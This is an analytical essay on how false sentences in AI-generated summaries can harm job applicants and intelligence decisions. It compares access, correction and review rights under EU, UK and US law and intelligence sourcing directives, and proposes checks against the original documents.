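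But this time saving depends on the summary including the decisive facts. If it leaves out the applicant's record of paying 140 staff on time, the recruiter has no claim to select and no link to follow. The recruiter can reduce this risk by starting from the job's requirements and searching the file for any that the summary lists as "not stated". If 300 of the 1,000 applicants need a search and each search takes the full 12 minutes, this adds 60 hours, for a total of 116. If nearly all of them need one, reading the résumés directly is faster.

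Reviewers also have to guess which claims will matter. The sentence about Maccabi's match against West Ham mentioned no trouble, so a hurried reviewer might not have checked it. Reviewers should therefore give a few randomly chosen claims from each batch the same check as the decisive ones.

The objection is strongest when there are many cases and each decision is easy to reverse. It is very weak when a single report could send armed personnel onto a foreign ship, because several hours of work on that report would be negligible compared with the operation.

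## Giving applicants notice, access and correction

An applicant can check a one-page profile of herself in a minute or two, because she can immediately spot a false sentence about her career. She could do this with less effort than anyone else, but she seldom sees the profile, and the law only sometimes gives her a right to it.

An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. A woman applies to operate a tower crane, a job that requires an operator's licence, and lists hers on the second page of her résumé. The software's summary reads "No crane operator's licence". A recruiter reads this and rejects her, and three weeks later the employer hires someone else. Under each law, somebody may have to tell her about the software, show her the sentence or correct it, but that can help her get this job only if it happens before the employer hires someone else.

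### Data-protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a strong right to see the sentence. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including a summary written by software. If she asks for her data, the employer normally has a month to send a copy, and can take two more months if the request is complex. In a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so an employer would struggle to withhold a summary by arguing that it contains opinions.

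The employer must take every reasonable step to keep its data accurate, whether or not anyone complains. Once the crane operator objects, the employer has to correct the sentence without undue delay and send the correction to whoever received the original, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. While the employer checks, she can demand that it stop using the disputed statement. She can also have missing information added, which would help if the summary had left out her licence.

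The weakness is that the applicant has to ask for the summary. A privacy notice must tell her how the employer uses her data, but nobody has to send her the summary with the rejection. Even if the record is corrected, the employer doesn't have to reconsider her.

A separate GDPR rule restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When an employer is allowed to make such a decision, the applicant can usually ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. The rule may not cover the crane operator, because a human recruiter rejected her. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. She could argue that the recruiter drew strongly on the summary, although it is uncertain whether the ruling extends to written summaries.

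The UK kept the rights of access and correction when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, provided that the employer informs applicants, lets them respond and offers human intervention. These safeguards apply when a decision had no meaningful human involvement. It is debatable whether a recruiter who rejects someone because of one sentence, without opening the résumé, is meaningfully involved.

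The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, accepts in its guidance on AI that some outputs are statistically informed guesses, and advises organisations to record them as such. An employer could hardly defend an output such as "No crane operator's licence" as a guess, because it looks like a fact and contradicts the résumé. After auditing makers of recruitment tools in 2024, the regulator told them to monitor accuracy as well as bias.

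### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

The employer will then have to tell the crane operator that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her. It will also have to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The developer must design the system so that the overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The act doesn't expressly require the overseers to open the résumé, though doing so would have saved her application.

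She will also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. That doesn't guarantee her a copy of the summary, but an honest explanation would have to mention the missing licence, which would be enough for her to recognise the mistake. The right to an explanation doesn't include a right of correction, so she would go back to the GDPR to have the sentence corrected.

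The act exempts some tasks that prepare for a human assessment, but it never exempts profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. A vendor would therefore have difficulty claiming the exemption for a tool that describes how well each applicant suits the job.

### The US Fair Credit Reporting Act

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest thing for applicants is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, set out its duties in their lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold. If the crane operator's summary counted as a "consumer report", they would work like this:

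1. Before obtaining the report, the employer tells her about it in a separate document and gets her permission.
2. The company that produces the report follows reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its contents.
3. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer sends her a copy and a description of her rights.
4. If she disputes the sentence, the company investigates, corrects it where necessary and notifies the employer.

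Of the laws discussed here, only this one would let her see the sentence before she is rejected. It concerns accuracy, so she wouldn't have to show that the mistake was related to her sex or race. But the act doesn't set how long the employer must wait for her reply, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate. The employer may have hired someone else by then.

Whether the crane operator has these rights depends on who produced the summary. The FCRA covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information on people to supply reports to others. An employer that runs its own model on résumés it receives is probably not supplying reports to anyone else. If so, she would have no FCRA rights over the summary or the false sentence in it.

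### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Eightfold's software ranks applicants with a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through an Eightfold web address in December 2025 and got no interview. She and Sruti Bhaumik, another rejected applicant, sued in California state court on 20 January 2026. The case is now in federal court there, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

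Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold does what a background-check company does. They allege that it combines the application with information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, data about other workers, and its own inferences about the applicant's personality and future career, then sells the result to employers. They say applicants get no copy and no chance to dispute it. The plaintiffs call the information "often inaccurate", but their account of Kistler's applications doesn't identify a false statement about her, so the suit is not evidence that Eightfold's software hallucinates. Kistler says nobody showed her the profile, which would have made any error in it very hard to identify.

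Eightfold denies that the act applies. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses applicant-supplied information for an employer's internal use. In a later brief, Eightfold denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports that a spokesman had earlier told Reuters that the company does not "scrape social media and the like".

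Lawyers and commentators have suggested further defences. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) mentions an exemption for information solely about "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling the software in which an employer stores its data, and that legislators should decide how to regulate such tools.

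The database comparison works if Eightfold only processes what each employer puts in. It is much weaker if the company adds outside information or reuses one employer's applicant data to assess people for another, as Kistler and Bhaumik allege based on its privacy policy. A ruling on the motion to dismiss won't settle which description is accurate, because at this stage a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

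Government guidance no longer helps much either. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau indicated that algorithmic scores used for employment decisions could be consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance under the Trump administration.

The plaintiffs may also have to show that they suffered concrete harm, which federal courts require in FCRA cases. California's appeal courts disagree about whether state courts require it too. One held in June 2026 that they don't, according to Mondaq's *California Courts Of Appeal Split On Standing Requirement* (2026). Harm is hardest to prove for applicants who can't see their files. The crane operator could point to a false sentence and a lost job, but only after somebody had shown her the sentence.

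As of early October 2026, the court had not ruled. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the court cancelled an August hearing and is deciding the motion on the written arguments. The article also warns employers not to treat the case as the vendor's problem. If the court decides that the scores are consumer reports, the employers' own duties will have applied all along, including toward applicants they have already rejected.

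### Colorado's exemption for summaries

Colorado has the most detailed of the new state laws. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions that automated technology "materially influences". The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

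The act may not cover the crane operator. It exempts a tool used solely to summarise or present information for human review. It also exempts the use of a broader system for that purpose, unless the system produces a score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. If the software gave her a 1 out of 5 and the recruiter relied on it, the act should apply. If the software produced only the summary, the employer would claim an exemption. She could reply that "No crane operator's licence" classifies her as unqualified, but the employer would answer that it is just a badly written summary.

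Leaving the decision to a person is a poor reason to exempt summarising as harmless if that person reads only the summary. A false sentence about a required licence can end an application more surely than a low score, which a recruiter might question.

If the act does apply, the employer must post a notice about the technology before using it. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe in plain language what part the technology played and explain her rights. She can then ask for the data about her and have factual errors corrected, including the missing licence. The act doesn't require employers to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so an employer could add the licence to her record without changing the 1 out of 5 she got because it was missing.

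She can also request "meaningful human review" of the rejection. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, including her résumé, and not default to the system's output. This review is close to the human checkpoint an employer should build anyway, but it comes after the rejection. The right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which an employer with 10,000 applicants may interpret narrowly.

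She couldn't sue under the act if the employer ignored her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The employer has to keep for three years records that demonstrate compliance, but the act doesn't specifically list the summaries among them.

Some of these gaps may close before January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a 26 October public hearing on draft rules. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft would define more closely when a system "materially influences" a decision and what a rejected applicant must receive. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, expects the draft to strengthen the reviewer's independence. Elon Musk's company xAI also has an open court challenge to the 2024 law, and can renew that challenge once the state adopts the final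 rules.

### Notice in other states, and laws against discrimination

California's general privacy law already gives applicants to larger businesses a right to see and correct their personal data. Further rules on automated decisions, including hiring, take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so whether they apply will again depend largely on what the recruiter did. A separate bill, which the legislature passed in August 2026 and supporters call the "No Robo Bosses Act", deals with firing and discipline, so it wouldn't help applicants who were never hired.

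Connecticut's governor signed a law on 27 May 2026 that will require employers, from 1 October 2027, to give applicants written notice before using automated technology in an employment decision, according to Ogletree Deakins. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. Such a notice might prompt the crane operator to ask questions, but it wouldn't reveal the sentence.

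Many of the other rules are about discrimination. New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. Connecticut's provisions on employment discrimination took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*. California's anti-discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and state agencies can consider an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it.

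The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is a discrimination case too. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims against Workday, which makes screening tools, under California's anti-discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). A win for the plaintiffs wouldn't establish that applicants have a right to an accurate summary.

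Discrimination law might apply to false summaries if they mainly affected one group, for instance because the model misreads foreign licences and most people who hold them belong to an ethnic minority. To bring such a claim, the crane operator would need evidence about many other applicants, even though her résumé already contains the evidence that her own summary is wrong.

### Whether a correction arrives in time

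Suppose the employer rejects the crane operator on day 0 and fills the job on day 21. Each law applies to her, and she sends every request as soon as she can. The table shows the latest day on which she should receive something useful.

| Law | What she receives | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA | The summary | Before day 0 |
| GDPR and UK law | The summary, on request | About day 30, or 90 if the request is complex |
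| California privacy law | Her data, on request | Day 45, or 90 with an extension |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A notice, then her data on request | Day 30 for the notice, about day 75 for the data |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | An explanation, on request | No fixed day |

The second Colorado figure adds the 45 days that the state's privacy law normally allows for answering a request for data:

30 + 45 = 75

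Apart from the FCRA, none of these laws guarantees that she will learn of the mistake while the job is open. A correction on day 75 could still help if she applies to the same employer again or if other employers see the same profile. It could also support a claim for compensation where the law allows one. But it could help her get this job only if the employer acted faster than most of these laws require.

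### The employers' objections

Employers' most practical objection is volume. Background checks usually come after a conditional offer, so few people receive a copy, whereas screening software assesses everyone who applies. Sending the messages is cheap, but somebody has to deal with the replies. Suppose an employer rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, a tenth of them dispute their summaries, and each dispute takes the 12 minutes needed to read a file:

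900 × 0.1 × 12 minutes = 18 hours

If all 900 replied, checking the replies would take 180 hours, nearly as long as reading every application. An employer can limit the work by asking only about required qualifications that the software failed to find. Most replies would then concern a single fact, and checking whether a résumé lists a licence takes much less than 12 minutes.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding how a score works than for withholding a statement about the applicant. A statement such as "No crane operator's licence" reveals nothing about how the software was built. The objection is stronger for rankings and personality inferences, because explaining them fully could reveal how a vendor weights its data. Colorado lets an employer withhold trade secrets but requires it to tell the applicant it has done so. In a 2025 case about credit assessment, the EU's Court of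 Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

Employers also worry that applicants will abuse the process, since some already claim skills they lack and an invitation to correct the record gives them another chance to do so. Employers can address this by treating a correction differently from a new claim. The crane operator only has to point to page two of the résumé she already submitted. Someone whose résumé doesn't mention a licence is making a new claim, and the employer can ask for the licence number and check it with the issuer. Telling applicants that they lack a requirement reveals little if the job advertisement already listed it.

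### A way to contest the summary before the decision

An employer can solve most of the timing problem by asking before it rejects anyone. When the software flags a required qualification as missing, the employer could send the applicant a message like this: "We could not find a crane operator's licence in your application. If you have one, please tell us where it appears or send the licence number by Friday." The crane operator could answer in two minutes. The employer wouldn't need to release the whole profile, although releasing it would expose more mistakes.

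Her application has to stay open until the deadline. Someone who didn't make the original assessment, and who has the power to reinstate her application, should then compare her answer with the résumé. If she is right, the employer must correct every copy of the summary and recalculate any score based on it, since correcting only the summary would leave her where she was. She should also hear what the reviewer decided and why.

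An employer can offer access and correction only if it still has the records. Mondaq's article on adverse-action procedures advises employers to sort out record retention before notice procedures, because nobody can correct a score that the employer has deleted or that the vendor won't release. The employer should keep at least the source file, the summary exactly as the recruiter saw it, any score, the model version and the date. Vendor contracts should guarantee the employer access to all of these.

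Asking applicants won't catch every error, least of all those in the applicant's favour. Some people won't reply because they have found another job, don't read the language well or assume that complaining is pointless. Silence is not evidence that a summary was right, so the random review of rejected applications has to include people who never answered.

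## Sourcing standards and outside review in intelligence work

A job applicant who sees a false sentence about herself can correct it in minutes, but a ship's owner can't correct an intelligence report on his cargo, because showing him the report might reveal whose messages the agency had intercepted. Someone inside the agency, or an appointed overseer with access to the evidence, therefore has to find the mistake. US intelligence agencies have had common standards for such checks since 2007, and most of them apply just as well to sentences written by an AI model.

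### What Directives 203 and 206 require

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the standards to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence.

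The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, covering areas such as describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering other explanations.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The note identifies who produced the source, when, and how a reader with the right clearance can find it. It should point to the most original source available. Analysts must also describe anything that affects the source's credibility, such as its age or a motive to deceive.

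Both directives were still on ODNI's list in July 2026. Analysts seem to approve of the standards in principle. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin surveyed 108 intelligence professionals for *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (2022) and found that they strongly endorsed every part of Directive 203. An opinion survey can't show whether analysts follow the directive under tight deadlines.

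### Checking a sentence about a ship's cargo

The manifest in the Chinese ship case isn't public, so the ship and documents here are invented. An analyst gives a chatbot three items:

- A manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps for a food-packaging company.
- An undated intercepted message reads, "The pumps have to arrive before the end of the month."
- A public web page explains that factories use vacuum pumps for packaging and that uranium enrichment plants use them too.

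The chatbot writes, "The ship is carrying 40 vacuum pumps for a nuclear weapons programme." The table applies the directives' main questions to that sentence.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the source? | The manifest lists 40 pumps. No document mentions a weapons programme. |
| How reliable is it? | The shipper could have lied on the manifest. The message has no date and doesn't name the ship. |
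| How likely is the conclusion? | The sentence presents it as certain. |
| What is fact and what is judgement? | The manifest's wording is information. That the packaging company is a front is an unstated assumption. The weapons purpose is a judgement. |
| What else could explain it? | The company packages food, or the message concerns a different shipment. |

The first answer exposes the unsupported inference if the analyst asks for the source of each claim separately. An endnote citing the manifest at the end of the sentence would look respectable, and a reader who checked it would find 40 pumps listed. Even "is carrying" goes slightly too far, because the analyst knows only what the manifest lists.

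For the third question, Directive 203 gives the terms that analysts must use when they express a likelihood:

| Chance | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

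"Possibly" is not on the list. An analyst can quote a port agent who used the word, but has to choose a more precise term for their own judgement.

Suppose that 1 in 50 shipments of this kind goes to a weapons programme, and that the intercepted message is ten times as likely to exist if this shipment is one of them. The odds that the pumps are for weapons are then

(1 ÷ 49) × 10 = 10 ÷ 49

which is a chance of 10 in 59, or about 17 per cent. The correct term is "very unlikely". To justify "likely", the message would have to be about 60 times as probable if the pumps were for weapons. An analyst will rarely have such exact figures, but even rough ones show how little a possible nuclear use proves when most buyers have an ordinary one.

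The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the evidence is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A version that meets the standards might read:

"The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps for a food-packaging company. The pumps are very unlikely to be for a nuclear weapons programme. We have low confidence in this judgement because the only message about the pumps is undated and may concern another shipment."

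A 17 per cent chance of nuclear cargo might still give a commander good reason to track the ship, but it is a much weaker reason to send an armed boarding party.

The standards test the reasoning in a report, but a model can follow their form without doing the reasoning. For example, it can write "very unlikely" without estimating a probability. A reviewer who checks only for endnotes and approved terms will pass such a report.

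### Gaps in the sourcing rules

Directive 206 lets an agency send a report without full sourcing if a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation makes it impractical, and reissue a complete version within 30 days. Forces could board a ship weeks before the reader learned that no source mentioned a weapons programme. The exception is understandable, but it lets agencies omit citations when a mistake could do the most harm. An agency could at least require sources for the one or two claims that justify the operation.

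The directive also applies only to the types of report that agencies have placed on a central list. It is unclear from published accounts whether the report on the Chinese ship was a listed type. Versions of a report for readers with lower clearances may have fewer citations or none, so those readers have to rely more on the author.

The record-keeping rules are more helpful. When analysts cite something short-lived, such as a phone conversation or a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. This wording seems to fit chatbots, though the drafters can hardly have had them in mind in 2015. If the rule applied to the ship report, the agency should have a record of the chatbot's answer until at least spring 2027, so investigators who began now could still read it.

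Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 ODNI issued a newer standard for citing public and commercial information, including the output of generative models. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the analyst has to document details that affect its output, such as the model version, settings and prompt.

The prompt matters most here. Babel Street, which sells intelligence software, gives a sample citation that reproduces the whole request, including the instruction to use a formal tone and cite National Geographic. In the ship example, asking "How could these pumps help a nuclear programme?" would produce an answer about nuclear uses for almost any pump. A reader who saw the prompt could tell whether the analyst had asked that or "What are these pumps for?"

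The standard covers public and commercial information, but the chatbot in the ship case also drew on intercepts. Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard also applies to analysis combining every type of source. If he is right, an analyst would have had to cite the chatbot for at least the public information it used. The analyst would still have needed to cite the manifest, because Directive 206 calls for the most original source.

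### Proposals for analysts who use AI

McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote his paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, asked what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to separate information, assumptions and judgements, and the other requires them to consider alternatives.

His main example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The suspect drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. A tool should report those details, with quotation marks around any wording it takes from the source, instead of writing that the suspect drove "evasively". It may then suggest that the suspect was trying to detect surveillance if it cites a source that describes such behaviour. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool has to revise its conclusion. It should also offer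 another plausible explanation and describe what makes it less convincing.

These are good test cases for an agency, which could plant the report about the second driver and check whether the summary changes. McMahon proposes the tests but doesn't report running them. His criterion that a judgement must be plausible and fit the evidence needs particular care because hallucinations are usually plausible.

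McMahon also proposes new wording for Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limits the wording to judgements because analysts often can't know whether AI helped to sort or process the data they receive. That limit is realistic, but it leaves a gap, because an analyst could reason carefully from a translation or summary in which a model had already dropped the word "possibly".

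He also recommends a permanent working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would invent scenarios for the use of AI in a crisis, and the Chinese ship would now be an obvious choice. Another would look for ways the tool could mislead analysts.

The essay on generative AI in the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* makes five recommendations. Agencies should mark which parts of a report came from AI and describe the prompts. They should protect dissent and the use of a devil's advocate, train analysts to recognise hallucinations, and keep logs so they can investigate mistakes. Analysts should also use several models, together with human judgement, to avoid converging on one answer.

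Marking the AI's contribution is easy when a model wrote one paragraph and a person wrote the next, but harder when a chatbot suggested an idea that an analyst then wrote up. The prompts and original answers are more informative in that case, because a reviewer can see when the idea first appeared. The advice to use several models is weaker, since models can make the same mistake. A person assigned to argue that the pumps are for packaging would probably help more than a second chatbot given the same prompt.

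### Labels, a second analyst and the original documents

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, already requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. It also holds staff responsible for conclusions they draw with AI's help and requires that they be able to challenge or reject its output.

The rule has large exceptions. Agencies can omit the label for operational or security reasons. The rule also exempts unmodified chatbots that anyone can use for free on the same terms, even though it makes no difference to the reader whether the tool was free. An analyst allowed to put public information into such a chatbot wouldn't have to label the result under this directive, but the citation standard might still require a reference.

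Readers who see an "AI-assisted" label on a report know to check it, but not what to check it against. If most reports carried the label, readers would also stop noticing it. A label such as "AI interpreted the manifest" would be more useful because it identifies the document to reopen.

Neither Directive 203 nor Directive 206 requires a second analyst to examine the evidence before seeing the first one's conclusion. An agency could add this step for any report that might lead to the use of force:

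1. A colleague sends the second analyst the original documents and an open question, such as "What is this ship carrying, and for whom?", but not the draft or the chatbot's answer.
2. The second analyst answers without AI and picks a term from the likelihood scale.
3. The two analysts compare their answers. If one wrote "likely" and the other "very unlikely", the operation waits until they have found the passage or assumption that explains the difference.

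The scale shows when analysts disagree. Without it, two analysts can both call a nuclear purpose "possible" while one means 10 per cent and the other 70.

Shortly before a planned operation, someone should also check the claims that justify it against the original documents. If the commander isn't cleared to read an intercept, someone who is must check it and sign for the result. Like any comparison with the source file, this wouldn't catch a lie on the manifest or an outdated record. Troops under attack can't wait for such a check, so the rule should cover only operations the military has time to plan.

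### Who reviews the agencies' work

Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate samples of its reports against the standards. ODNI runs a wider programme that reviews selected subjects or regions each year and reports its findings to Congress. These reviews can reveal that an agency often confuses fact with judgement, but they usually come too late to stop an operation.

Analysts who think a report breaks the standards can complain in confidence to an official called an ombuds. They must normally try their own agency's procedure first, unless they believe it won't protect their identity. ODNI's ombuds holds no other post there and can open an inquiry. An analyst who suspects that colleagues are passing off a chatbot's guesses as intelligence can use this process. The ship's owner can't, because the ombuds serves analysts and he doesn't know the report exists.

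Directive 505 adds periodic audits of AI systems and a procedure for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate. Each agency audits its own systems. Outside reviewers would learn more if they could draw reports at random, including ones that nobody acted on, and read the source files behind them. They would also need a record of which reports involved AI to tell whether those reports contain more errors than others.

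### US policy in late 2026

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, set minimum practices for managing the risks of AI in national security. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance".

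The effect on Directive 505 is unclear. Its minimum risk practices come from the 2024 memorandum, so they have lost their basis. The rule on telling recipients about AI could survive, because it doesn't mention the memorandum and the directive cites several laws as its authority. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that the reports it receives will be labeled. Directives 203 and 206 don't depend on either memorandum.

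Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, explains the new policy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The policy requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the government will build its own tests for them. Companies may not disable or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, so an agency should know when to repeat its tests. But a system that passes every test can still write a false sentence about one ship, so testing doesn't replace checking the report.

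The memorandum leaves accountability with agency leaders and military commanders. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into forthcoming defence and intelligence legislation. One advantage of legislation is that changing it takes a vote, whereas a president can replace a memorandum with a signature, as both administrations' policies illustrate.

The Pentagon's AI strategy dates from January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. The strategy includes programmes for intelligence and operational planning, and wider access to generative AI. Much will depend on whether review by a second reader is treated as a safeguard or as a bureaucratic barrier.

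### The case for speed

Supporters of faster adoption argue that caution also has drawbacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to meet surging demand for AI and give soldiers and intelligence staff the best systems, while ensuring responsible use. Nguyen likewise describes speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off.

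There is a good argument for this. Agencies collect more than their staff can read, and a warning is useless if nobody reads it in time. McMahon mentions that China's intelligence services already use AI to identify foreign intelligence officers, so a slow agency may expose its own people. Directive 203 itself makes timeliness a standard, so even a perfectly sourced report fails if it arrives too late to act on.

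Critics doubt that the safeguards will keep up. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

The argument for speed is strongest in the early stages. If a model translates 10,000 messages overnight and flags 50 for an analyst, it may find a threat that people would have missed, and the analyst can still read all 50. Speed is a weak reason to skip the last check on a single report, because an operation that an agency stops by mistake can often go ahead the next day. It becomes a stronger reason only when the target will disappear in the meantime.

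### The EU's exclusion and the warning to British police

The EU's AI Act wouldn't give the ship's owner any rights either. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a government agency or a private contractor. EU members remain responsible for their own national security, so the checks on an intelligence service depend on national law and overseers.

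The exclusion depends on the purpose for which the software is used. If an intelligence service lends its summarising tool to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. But the act's strictest duties cover only the uses it lists as high-risk, which might not include a report on visiting football supporters. A company that sells the same tool for civilian and security work must meet the act's requirements for the civilian market, which may indirectly benefit the security customer.

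The act does not cover British police. In October 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, warned that officers could commit misconduct without realising it because they don't know which uses of AI their force permits. It had written to the National Police Chiefs' Council after forces referred cases in which staff had allegedly broken the rules on AI use. It is running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knows of others that forces have handled themselves.

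The watchdog wants every force to have a clear AI policy, update it often and train staff to apply it. Copilot can still give false answers when a force permits its use, so a useful policy would also tell officers to record the prompt and confirm each claim in another source before putting it in a report.

A policy that relies mainly on punishment could make errors harder to find. An officer who fears dismissal for using a chatbot has a reason to hide it, and if they do, the next reader will assume a colleague wrote the text. Forces could encourage honesty by treating officers who promptly disclose an unapproved search much more leniently than those who conceal one.

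### Security-clearance vetting

Hiring and national security overlap when a job requires a clearance to handle secret material. Investigators check the applicant's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official decides whether to grant access. Suppose a model summarised an interview in which a neighbour said, "I never saw him drunk, but his brother has a drinking problem." If the summary attributed the drinking problem to the applicant, he could lose the job and his chance at every later job that requires a clearance.

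He would have a better chance of correcting the error than the ship's owner would. When a US agency denies someone access to classified information, Executive Order 12968, from 1995, entitles that person to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits. He can request the documents behind the decision, as far as records law allows, then reply in writing and appeal to a panel. The interview notes would show whose drinking the neighbour had described.

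The agency should keep those notes as well as any summary, since an explanation based only on the summary would repeat the mistake. As in ordinary hiring, it should also ask the applicant about a damaging claim before it decides. The head of an agency can withhold parts of the procedure in a particular case to protect national security. If that happens, someone who hasn't relied on the summary should read the original notes on the applicant's behalf.
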